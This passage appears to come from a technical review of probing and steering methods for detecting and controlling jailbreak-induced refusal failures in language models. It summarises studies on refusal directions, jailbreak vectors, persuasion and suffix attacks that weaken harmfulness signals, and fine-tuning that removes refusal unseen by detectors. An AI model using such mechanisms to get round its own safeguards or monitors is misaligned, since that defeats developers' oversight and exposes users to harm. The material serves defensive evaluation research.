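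The calculation assumes that prompts from every route vary equally along every other route's direction. That variation is the noise that sharing adds, so sharing adds less noise where the prompts vary less. This may help explain a result in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), which trained probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct on seven question-answering tasks. The weight vectors for most pairs of tasks had low cosine similarity, and probes trained on six tasks lost a good deal of accuracy in ranking answers on the seventh. Yet a probe trained on all seven was only slightly worse than each task's own probe.

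The researchers conclude that a model has several "irreconcilable" geometries of truth. Their joint probe is evidence against that reading of the ranking claim, because its single direction works almost as well as seven. Their pessimism about new tasks is better supported. The best combination they found of the other six probes' directions still fell short of the target's own probe, even though they used labels from the target task to choose the weights, so the other tasks did not contain everything needed to find the target's direction.

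### A gap caused by the fitting method

How a probe is fitted can also create a gap. *Geometry-Lite* compares two linear methods for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, using nine models and seven safety benchmarks. One method uses the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations, and the other fits a boundary by logistic regression. Both score the last prompt token at every layer and combine the layers' scores.

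| Measure | Class means | Optimised boundary |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all benchmarks in training | 0.911 | 0.954 |
| AUROC, mean over held-out benchmarks | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Separation in training, three hard benchmarks held out in turn | 1.06 | 2.80 |
| Separation on the held-out hard benchmark | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The two methods have the same held-out average, but the optimised boundary does better on familiar benchmarks, so its gap between familiar and held-out performance is about three times as large (0.065 against 0.022). An evaluator who looked only at the gap would wrongly think it transferred much worse.

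The separation in the last two rows is the distance between the safe and unsafe averages, divided by the spread within each class. On the hard benchmarks, class means kept about 92% of their training separation, while the optimised boundary kept 31%. Some of the boundary's loss is probably ordinary overfitting, because its training figure appears to come from the same prompts used to fit it.

An invented example shows how the same activations can produce both results. Suppose unsafe prompts raise the first entry of the activation by 2, with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, a formatting quirk means they also raise the second entry by 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The class-mean direction is (2, 0.5), so it relies mostly on the first entry. The optimised direction for the training data weights each entry by its shift divided by its variance, which gives (2, 50).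 On familiar data, the class-mean direction has an AUROC of 0.93 and the optimised direction 0.9999. On a new route without the quirk, the class-mean direction falls to 0.92 and the optimised direction to 0.70.

Class means don't always transfer better than an optimised boundary. They would do badly if the quirk caused a large shift, and in *Geometry-Lite* the better method depended on the benchmark. Class means scored 0.877 on ToxicChat and 0.868 on DoNotAnswer, while the optimised boundary scored 0.799 and 0.933. The benchmarks are also collections of prompts, and only some contain jailbreaks. Still, if one fitting method fails on a held-out route and another succeeds on the same activations, the first method's failure doesn't show that the direction is missing.

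### Negated statements and the second dimension

Researchers studying truth probes followed up one held-out failure and found its cause. Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that a classifier trained on statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that it had learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training data. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) examined why, using statements on six topics and their negated versions. They read the activation at each statement's last token, in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

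They modelled the activation as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for the set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

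In this model, the shift from false to true is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A class-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P. Its separation on negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two directions have equal lengths, the probe performs at chance, as in the example with routes A and B. If t_P is longer, the probe reverses the order, and if t_G is longer, the probe transfers.

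Projecting onto t_G alone separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on topics left out of training. The original failure therefore did not show that one coordinate was too few for ranking. The researchers needed the second dimension to explain the failure and to separate the general direction from the one that depends on negation.

Affirmative and negated statements needed slightly different cut-offs on t_G, so Bürger and colleagues built a detector that combines t_G with a separately learned direction for whether a statement is negated. It does not use t_P. The detector was 93.9% accurate on unseen topics, but ordinary logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement reached 94.6%, so adding negated examples to the training data was enough for those topics.

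The two methods differed more on a harder test of 104 role-play replies from the model, 49 of them lies. The new detector was right 93.8% of the time, a class-mean probe 90.5% and logistic regression 79%. The class-mean probe had been slightly behind logistic regression on unseen topics, so their order reversed under a larger shift, much as it did on the hard safety benchmarks.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the failure depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but generalised well by the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained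 more. If these shares roughly follow the squared lengths, the formula above predicts reversal, then chance, then transfer.

A test at layer 7 would have suggested that affirmative and negated statements have opposite truth directions, but a test a few layers later would have found a shared one. The shared direction also has limits. On statements that require counting cities in a list of five, a probe trained on those statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 at layer 25, while one trained on an easier version with two cities reached only 0.57.

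### Tests to run after a held-out failure

The most direct check is to train one probe on all the routes, including the one it failed on, and score each route separately on new prompts and new requests. Each route should have equal weight in training, or a route with few examples may have too little influence on the direction. The evaluator also needs to train a separate probe on each route for comparison. If a route's own probe fails, a linear probe can't detect the switch on that route at the chosen layer and token, so the test can't show whether the routes share a direction. If the joint probe does nearly as well as every route's own probe, one direction is enough for ranking, and the earlier probe failed because its training didn't find that direction.

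One direction is too few when each route's own probe works on new prompts but no joint probe does. The evaluator should try several layers and both fitting methods before drawing that conclusion. The conclusion also depends on the performance required. In the example with nine routes at right angles, one direction is enough for an AUROC of 0.76 but not for catching half of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

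Ying and colleagues ran this check on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth, such as empirical, logical or fictional, transferred well to the other four. On sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55. A single linear probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Its scores came from cross-validation, so overfitting to the training prompts can't explain them. But they don't show that the probe would detect a new kind of lie, and the researchers warn that new kinds may evade even a broadly trained detector.

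A transfer matrix gives more detail about which routes share a direction. The evaluator trains one probe on each of the K routes, tests it on every route and records the K² scores. Groups of routes that transfer only among themselves suggest that each group needs its own direction. Azizian and colleagues found that three factual-question tasks formed such a group, while biology and mathematics remained separate. The matrix should also include a measure that depends on the scores themselves, not just their ranking. In the six-by-six test by Qin and colleagues, every AUROC was 1.000, but the typical log-loss was 0.15 to 0.27 for probes trained on one type of injection and 0.03 to 0.04 for probes trained on all six. Log-loss penalises a low probability for the correct label, and these values correspond to typical probabilities of about 76–86% and 96–97%.

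If an AUROC is well below 0.5 because a coordinate is reversed on every route, changing the coordinate's sign fixes it. The intent score that Luo and colleagues tested was reversed in all five templates, with successful attacks scoring lower on average than failed ones. Subtracting each template's average from its scores raised the AUROC from 0.220 to 0.333, so differences between templates accounted for part of the reversal.

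If a coordinate is reversed on only some routes, those routes conflict with the others, but a single coordinate may still work for all of them. Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements went against what the user expected and counted as lies. A probe trained on this data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, but the joint probe worked on both. In the Gaussian model, if two shifts have length 3 and the probe for one has an AUROC of 0.28 on the other, the shifts point about 106° apart, and the best shared direction still has an AUROC of 0.90 on both. A pair of routes has no shared direction only if their shifts point in exactly opposite directions.

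The evaluator can test whether more coordinates would help by comparing a one-direction detector with one that uses two or three directions. Extra directions will always fit the training routes at least as well, so only an improvement on routes left out of training counts. Azizian and colleagues tested a much more flexible detector with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chose between them. On an unseen task, it did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. A detector with more capacity still can't learn a direction that isn't evident in its training data, so a two-dimensional probe trained only on route A would learn nothing about route B.

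The evaluator can also vary the number of training routes. The next table again uses the Gaussian model, with shifts of length 3 and a class-mean probe. Every pair of shifts has a cosine similarity of 0.25 in one case and 0 in the other.

| Training routes | Familiar, overlapping | Held out, overlapping | Familiar, right angles | Held out, right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.702 | 0.983 | 0.500 |
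| 4 | 0.920 | 0.789 | 0.856 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.773 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.876 | 0.835 | 0.702 | 0.500 |

The gap shrinks in both cases. When the shifts overlap, it shrinks partly because the probe gets better at detecting new routes. When they are at right angles, the held-out AUROC stays at 0.5, and the gap shrinks only because the probe gets worse on familiar routes. A shrinking gap therefore doesn't show which case holds, but a rising held-out AUROC is evidence of a common component.

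Results on real data suggest that training on more datasets can improve transfer. Ying and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found truth probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while those trained on more than 40 transferred robustly. Azizian's group trained on only six tasks in each fold, so the held-out failures they found might not persist with many more.

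### Why success does not establish a single mechanism

A good score on held-out routes supports the ranking claim, but it doesn't show that the routes work the same way. Suppose a probe trained on A and B learns the direction (1, 1), and the next route has the shift (2.12, 2.12). The probe detects this route with an AUROC of 0.983, higher than on either training route. The route combines two unrelated changes, and the probe adds them. A shared writing style could also produce a high score without any common effect on refusal.

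Several different directions can also work equally well. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their domains, removed its direction from the activations and trained another on what was left. Repeating this gave five orthogonal directions, each accurate across all the domains. The first was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing the general directions, they still found others that worked in one domain but were near chance elsewhere. High transfer for one probe therefore doesn't show which direction the model uses, or whether it uses only one.

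The routes may also differ early in the model and converge just before the reply begins, so a probe that reads those later activations could transfer to every route. To find out whether the model depends on the probe's direction, researchers have to change the activations and observe what the model does.

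## Evidence from steering and from comparing directions

Steering experiments test whether a model uses a particular direction in its activations when it refuses. Researchers add that direction to the activations while the model runs, or remove the activations' component along it, and see whether the model's answers change. If a random direction of the same length has much less effect, the original direction probably influences the behaviour.

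The results seem to conflict. Some researchers found that a single direction turns refusal on and off, or that a direction taken from one jailbreak blocks other jailbreaks. Others found several directions with separate effects. Few of these researchers varied the attack route, so much of this evidence is only indirectly relevant to the one-coordinate hypothesis.

### One direction for plain requests

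Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, none of them jailbreaks, to find one direction for each model. They chose it for its effect on behaviour, not its accuracy as a classifier. Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals on 100 new harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

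Removing the direction did not always remove refusal. With their default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, three altered Llama-2 models gave harmful answers to only 4.4% to 22.6% of HarmBench requests. Without it, they gave harmful answers to 61.0% to 79.9%. Some other signal presumably kept the models refusing when the guidelines were present.

The study includes one test on an attack route that the researchers did not use to find the refusal direction. On Qwen 1.8B, they added a single optimised suffix to 128 harmful requests and measured the similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. Similarity was high for plain requests and for requests with random suffixes of the same length, but fell to about the level of harmless prompts with the optimised suffix. The random suffixes rule out extra text as the cause, so this is good evidence that the similarity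 tracks the switch for that suffix. However, the test covers only one suffix on one small model, and the similarity would make a poor alarm because it was about the same for successful attacks as for harmless prompts.

### Jailbreak vectors that work across routes

Ball and colleagues ran the broadest steering test across routes, using four models (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B). For each of 12 to 14 effective jailbreak types per model, they calculated the average change in activation when the jailbreak was added to a request. They then subtracted each of these "jailbreak vectors" while the model processed 20 successful prompts of each type.

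All the jailbreak prompts had worked before the vectors were subtracted. Afterwards, an average of between 0 and 13.9% still worked, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector. Subtracting the vector from GCG, an attack whose suffixes read as gibberish, stopped every tested jailbreak on the three models where that vector was used.

These averages include the type that supplied the vector, but excluding it would make little difference. The highest average, 13.9%, means that 36 of 260 prompts still worked. Even if the vector stopped all 20 prompts of its own type, the success rate for the other types would be 36 of 240, or 15%.

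The vectors also pointed in similar directions, with pairwise cosine similarities that were all positive and mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. If 13 vectors of equal length all have a similarity of 0.5 with one another, about 54% of each one's squared length lies along their common average, and the rest is specific to smaller groups or single types. Because the similarities are all positive, the average also has a positive similarity with every vector, so a shared direction exists in the sense of the previous section.

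However, these vectors compare jailbreaks with plain requests, not successful jailbreaks with failed ones, so part of what they share may come from wrapping a request in extra instructions. Subtracting any of them also moves the activation back towards that of a plain harmful request, which the model would refuse. The steering result shows that one change can undo many jailbreaks, but the jailbreaks may have worked in different ways. The averages also cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show how often the same change would make a model refuse harmless ones.

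Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests had the opposite effect. The models complied with 27% to 93% of the requests, depending on the model and vector, compared with 0% to 19% when a random vector was added. This supports a causal role for the vectors, though again not necessarily a single mechanism.

Ball's group checked whether the common mechanism might be that jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal. Most successful jailbreaks did lower it, but the size of the drop did not correspond to the success rate. Jailbreaks that hid the request among poetry tasks lowered the signal more than most, yet succeeded on only 30% to 63% of requests across MPT and three other models. On Qwen, an "evil confidant" persona lowered the signal much less and succeeded on 97% of requests.

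### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests whether harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Zhao et al. took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's message and the refusal direction from the last template token before the reply. On Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

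Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama-3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. To test whether the directions have different roles, the researchers reversed the meaning of the answers by asking, after each request, whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For harmless requests, the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to affect the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction seems to affect its tendency to refuse.

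The harmfulness signal often stayed high in successful jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes or prompt templates, but persuasion sometimes suppressed it. The same study's detector, Latent Guard, reads only this signal. Its reference examples were 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions, which included none of the three attacks. The table gives the percentage of successful jailbreaks that Latent Guard flagged.

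| Model | Optimised suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

Detection was weakest on persuasion for both Llama models, which would be expected if persuasion makes the models represent a request as less harmful. The results use a fixed threshold, so they don't show how much of the drop in detection comes from poor ranking.

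Behaviour switches caused by fine-tuning are harder to detect with any coordinate read from the prompt. The researchers trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal barely changed, and the researchers report a similar result for the refusal signal. Behaviour can therefore switch while both signals stay nearly the same, at least when the attacker changes the model instead of the prompt.

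### Several directions that control refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that more than one direction can control refusal. They searched for directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models by optimising the directions' effect on behaviour, and in every model they found a cone of up to five dimensions. A cone contains all the non-negative combinations of a set of basis directions, and here every combination was meant to control refusal. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest samples became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

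The basis directions are at right angles but can still depend on each other, because a later layer can compute one signal from another. Removing one direction did reduce the model's use of another at right angles to it. The researchers therefore set a stricter condition that removing either direction must leave the other's reading unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that affected refusal more than random ones did, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect, so they don't seem to be copies of one signal.

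This is strong evidence against a single controlling direction. It is weaker evidence against a single coordinate that tracks the switch, because a change along any basis direction of a five-dimensional cone also appears along the cone's central direction, at 1/√5, or about 45%, of its size, as with the routes at right angles in the previous section.

Wollschläger and colleagues found the directions using plain harmful and harmless requests, and most of their tests also used plain requests. In one experiment, they optimised suffixes both to produce compliance and to suppress one of the independent directions. These suffixes worked on 36% of requests, so a prompt can influence that direction. The experiment doesn't show whether role-play, translation or ordinary suffix attacks do so. They also note that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept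 them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and gives a separate direction for each. The kinds include refusing on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. The directions differ, with the safety-related ones closer to each other than to the rest. Yet steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The proposed explanation is that all kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features shape the style of each kind.

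Directions that look different can therefore still control behaviour through a shared component. Zhao's group found that refusal directions were similar across categories of harm, while harmfulness directions varied more. This is compatible with the 2026 finding because the 2026 comparison also covers refusals unrelated to harm. Neither comparison used a held-out attack route.

### Steering with non-linear probes

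Kirch and colleagues, whose probes often failed on held-out attacks, also used probes to steer their five models. For a linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of its weight vector. For the MLP and transformer probes, they repeatedly adjusted the activations to move the probe's output towards a chosen value. They limited the strength of every change to preserve performance on a general knowledge test. The table gives the average percentage of 100 plain harmful requests that the models complied with. Without steering, they complied with 21.0%.

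| Probe used for steering | Steered towards compliance | Steered towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27.8 | 15.2 |
| Transformer | 24.4 | 12.8 |
| MLP | 41.0 | 4.8 |

The MLP probe had by far the largest effect in both directions. When steering towards refusal, it reduced compliance more than fine-tuning the models on the same data, which left compliance at 11.8%. Kirch's group concludes that features linked to jailbreak success are encoded non-linearly. But a general advantage for non-linear probes would not explain why the transformer probe, which is also non-linear, raised compliance less than the linear probe did.

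The steering methods also differ, because the linear method makes the same change to every activation, while the MLP method adapts the change to each one. A fairer comparison would move each activation along the linear direction until the linear probe reached its own target. If the MLP still had a much larger effect, the case for non-linear features would be stronger.

The probes were trained on 35 attack methods, but the steering test used plain requests. The test doesn't show, for example, whether steering with a probe trained without role-play attacks could restore refusal under role-play. It also doesn't conflict with the findings of Arditi and colleagues, who chose their linear direction for its causal effect. A direction trained to classify prompts may steer poorly even if another linear direction would steer well.

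### Why a good detector may control little

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) shows that how well a direction detects harmful prompts can differ greatly from how well it controls a model's behaviour. The main test covers 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, each with its own harmfulness direction derived from 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless instructions. On average, the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

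The directions also transferred well to new datasets. The mean AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary harmless instructions was 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.962 on JailbreakBench. The abstract describes three harm benchmarks as held out, but the third set of harmful prompts came from AdvBench, which also supplied the training examples. All the prompts were plain English requests, so the study tests transfer between datasets but not between attack routes.

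In four of the 12 models, developers had removed the refusal direction. These models' AUROCs were within 0.003 of those for the corresponding chat models. The signal was therefore almost as easy to detect in models that no longer turned it into refusals.

In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer found an angle of about 73° between a harmfulness direction that used activations from the whole prompt and a refusal direction from the last token before the reply. Removing the refusal direction changed AUROC by at most 0.02 when the detector used the whole prompt, but lowered it by 0.19 to 0.40 when the detector used the last token. How much a direction appears to matter for detection can therefore depend on which tokens the detector uses.

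An invented example shows how a good detector can be a poor direction for steering. Suppose harmful prompts raise two entries of the activation by 2. The first entry has a standard deviation of 1 and causes refusal. The second has a standard deviation of 0.5 but doesn't affect the answer. If the noise in the two entries is independent, the best linear detector weights them in the ratio 1 to 4, so it relies mostly on the second entry. Moving the activation by 2 units along the direction of the detector's weights changes the first entry by only 0.49, so steering would have little effect.

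Removing the first entry would stop the model from refusing, but the second entry would still give an AUROC of 0.998. The first entry alone would give an AUROC of 0.921. The detector and the steering direction are therefore each better at their own task, even though both are linear and come from the same activations.

### A coordinate defined by competing outputs

Most of these directions come from comparing prompts. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, compare possible outputs instead. They average the activations for phrases that express a desirable output to get a vector B, and do the same for an undesirable output to get D. For the current text's activation r, the coordinate is

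x = r·(D − B)

The theory predicts desirable output when x is negative and undesirable output when it is positive. Johnson and Huo also used a simpler version in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026). In their example, B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and the prompt is A = (0.4, −0.3). The prompt alone gives x = −0.11, so the output starts as desirable. But B gives x = +0.08, so as desirable outputs accumulate and take up more of the model's attention, x can rise above zero and the output changes. Adding text with the vector (0.2, 0.2), which gives x = +0.12, makes the change happen sooner.

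Huo and Johnson tested the coordinate on seven GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. With no parameters fitted to individual models, it correctly predicted whether the change would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. In the earlier study, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, only three more than a rule that always predicted an immediate change. Both studies also reused prompts across models.

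These experiments concern shifts in generated text, such as from saying that the Earth is round to saying that it is flat. They use GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which are not chat models trained to refuse, and neither study tests jailbreak routes. The coordinate is still relevant because it can be built without attack examples. An evaluator could build B from a chat model's refusals and D from its harmful answers, then test whether x predicts jailbreak success on every route.

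### Different routes to the same late signal

Routes could differ early in the model but converge just before the reply. Suppose, for example, that the refusal signal is the harm signal multiplied by the share of attention the model gives to the request. An attack that makes the request seem less harmful and one that draws attention away from it would then both weaken the refusal signal.

| Prompt | Harm signal | Attention to request | Refusal signal |
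|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Persuasion | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Optimised suffix | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A probe trained on persuasion using only early signals would learn to use the harm signal and would miss the suffix attack. A probe on the refusal signal could use a cut-off of 0.5 for both persuasion and the suffix attack, and raising that signal would restore refusal on both.

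Some evidence supports the mechanisms in this example. In Zhao's experiments, persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal. On Qwen 1.8B, Arditi's group found that the optimised suffix drew attention away from the harmful request in the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Refusal also seems to form late, since refusal rates fell from 96–100% to 59–85% when Zhao's models answered without the template tokens that follow the user's message.

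This would also explain why Ball's vectors could work across jailbreaks while Kirch's probes failed on new ones. Kirch's main probes averaged activations over all layers, which mixes early signals specific to an attack with later signals that attacks may share.

However, a shared late signal can't explain every result. Chua and colleagues found that some reworded prompts scored high on refusal even though Llama-3.1-8B complied with them. A signal read before the reply also can't account for attacks that supply the reply's opening words, because these attacks leave the prompt's activations unchanged.

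Adding steering to leave-one-route-out validation would test prediction and control together. For each held-out route, the evaluator would find a direction using the other routes and measure how well it separates successful from failed attempts on the held-out one. The evaluator would then steer the successful attempts towards refusal along that direction, with a random direction for comparison, and apply the same change to harmless prompts in the same wrapper. If the direction predicts success but doesn't restore refusal, it can help detect attacks but gives little control over the model's response. If it restores refusal on the attacks and leaves the harmless prompts alone but predicts success poorly, the model may share a direction that controls refusal across routes.
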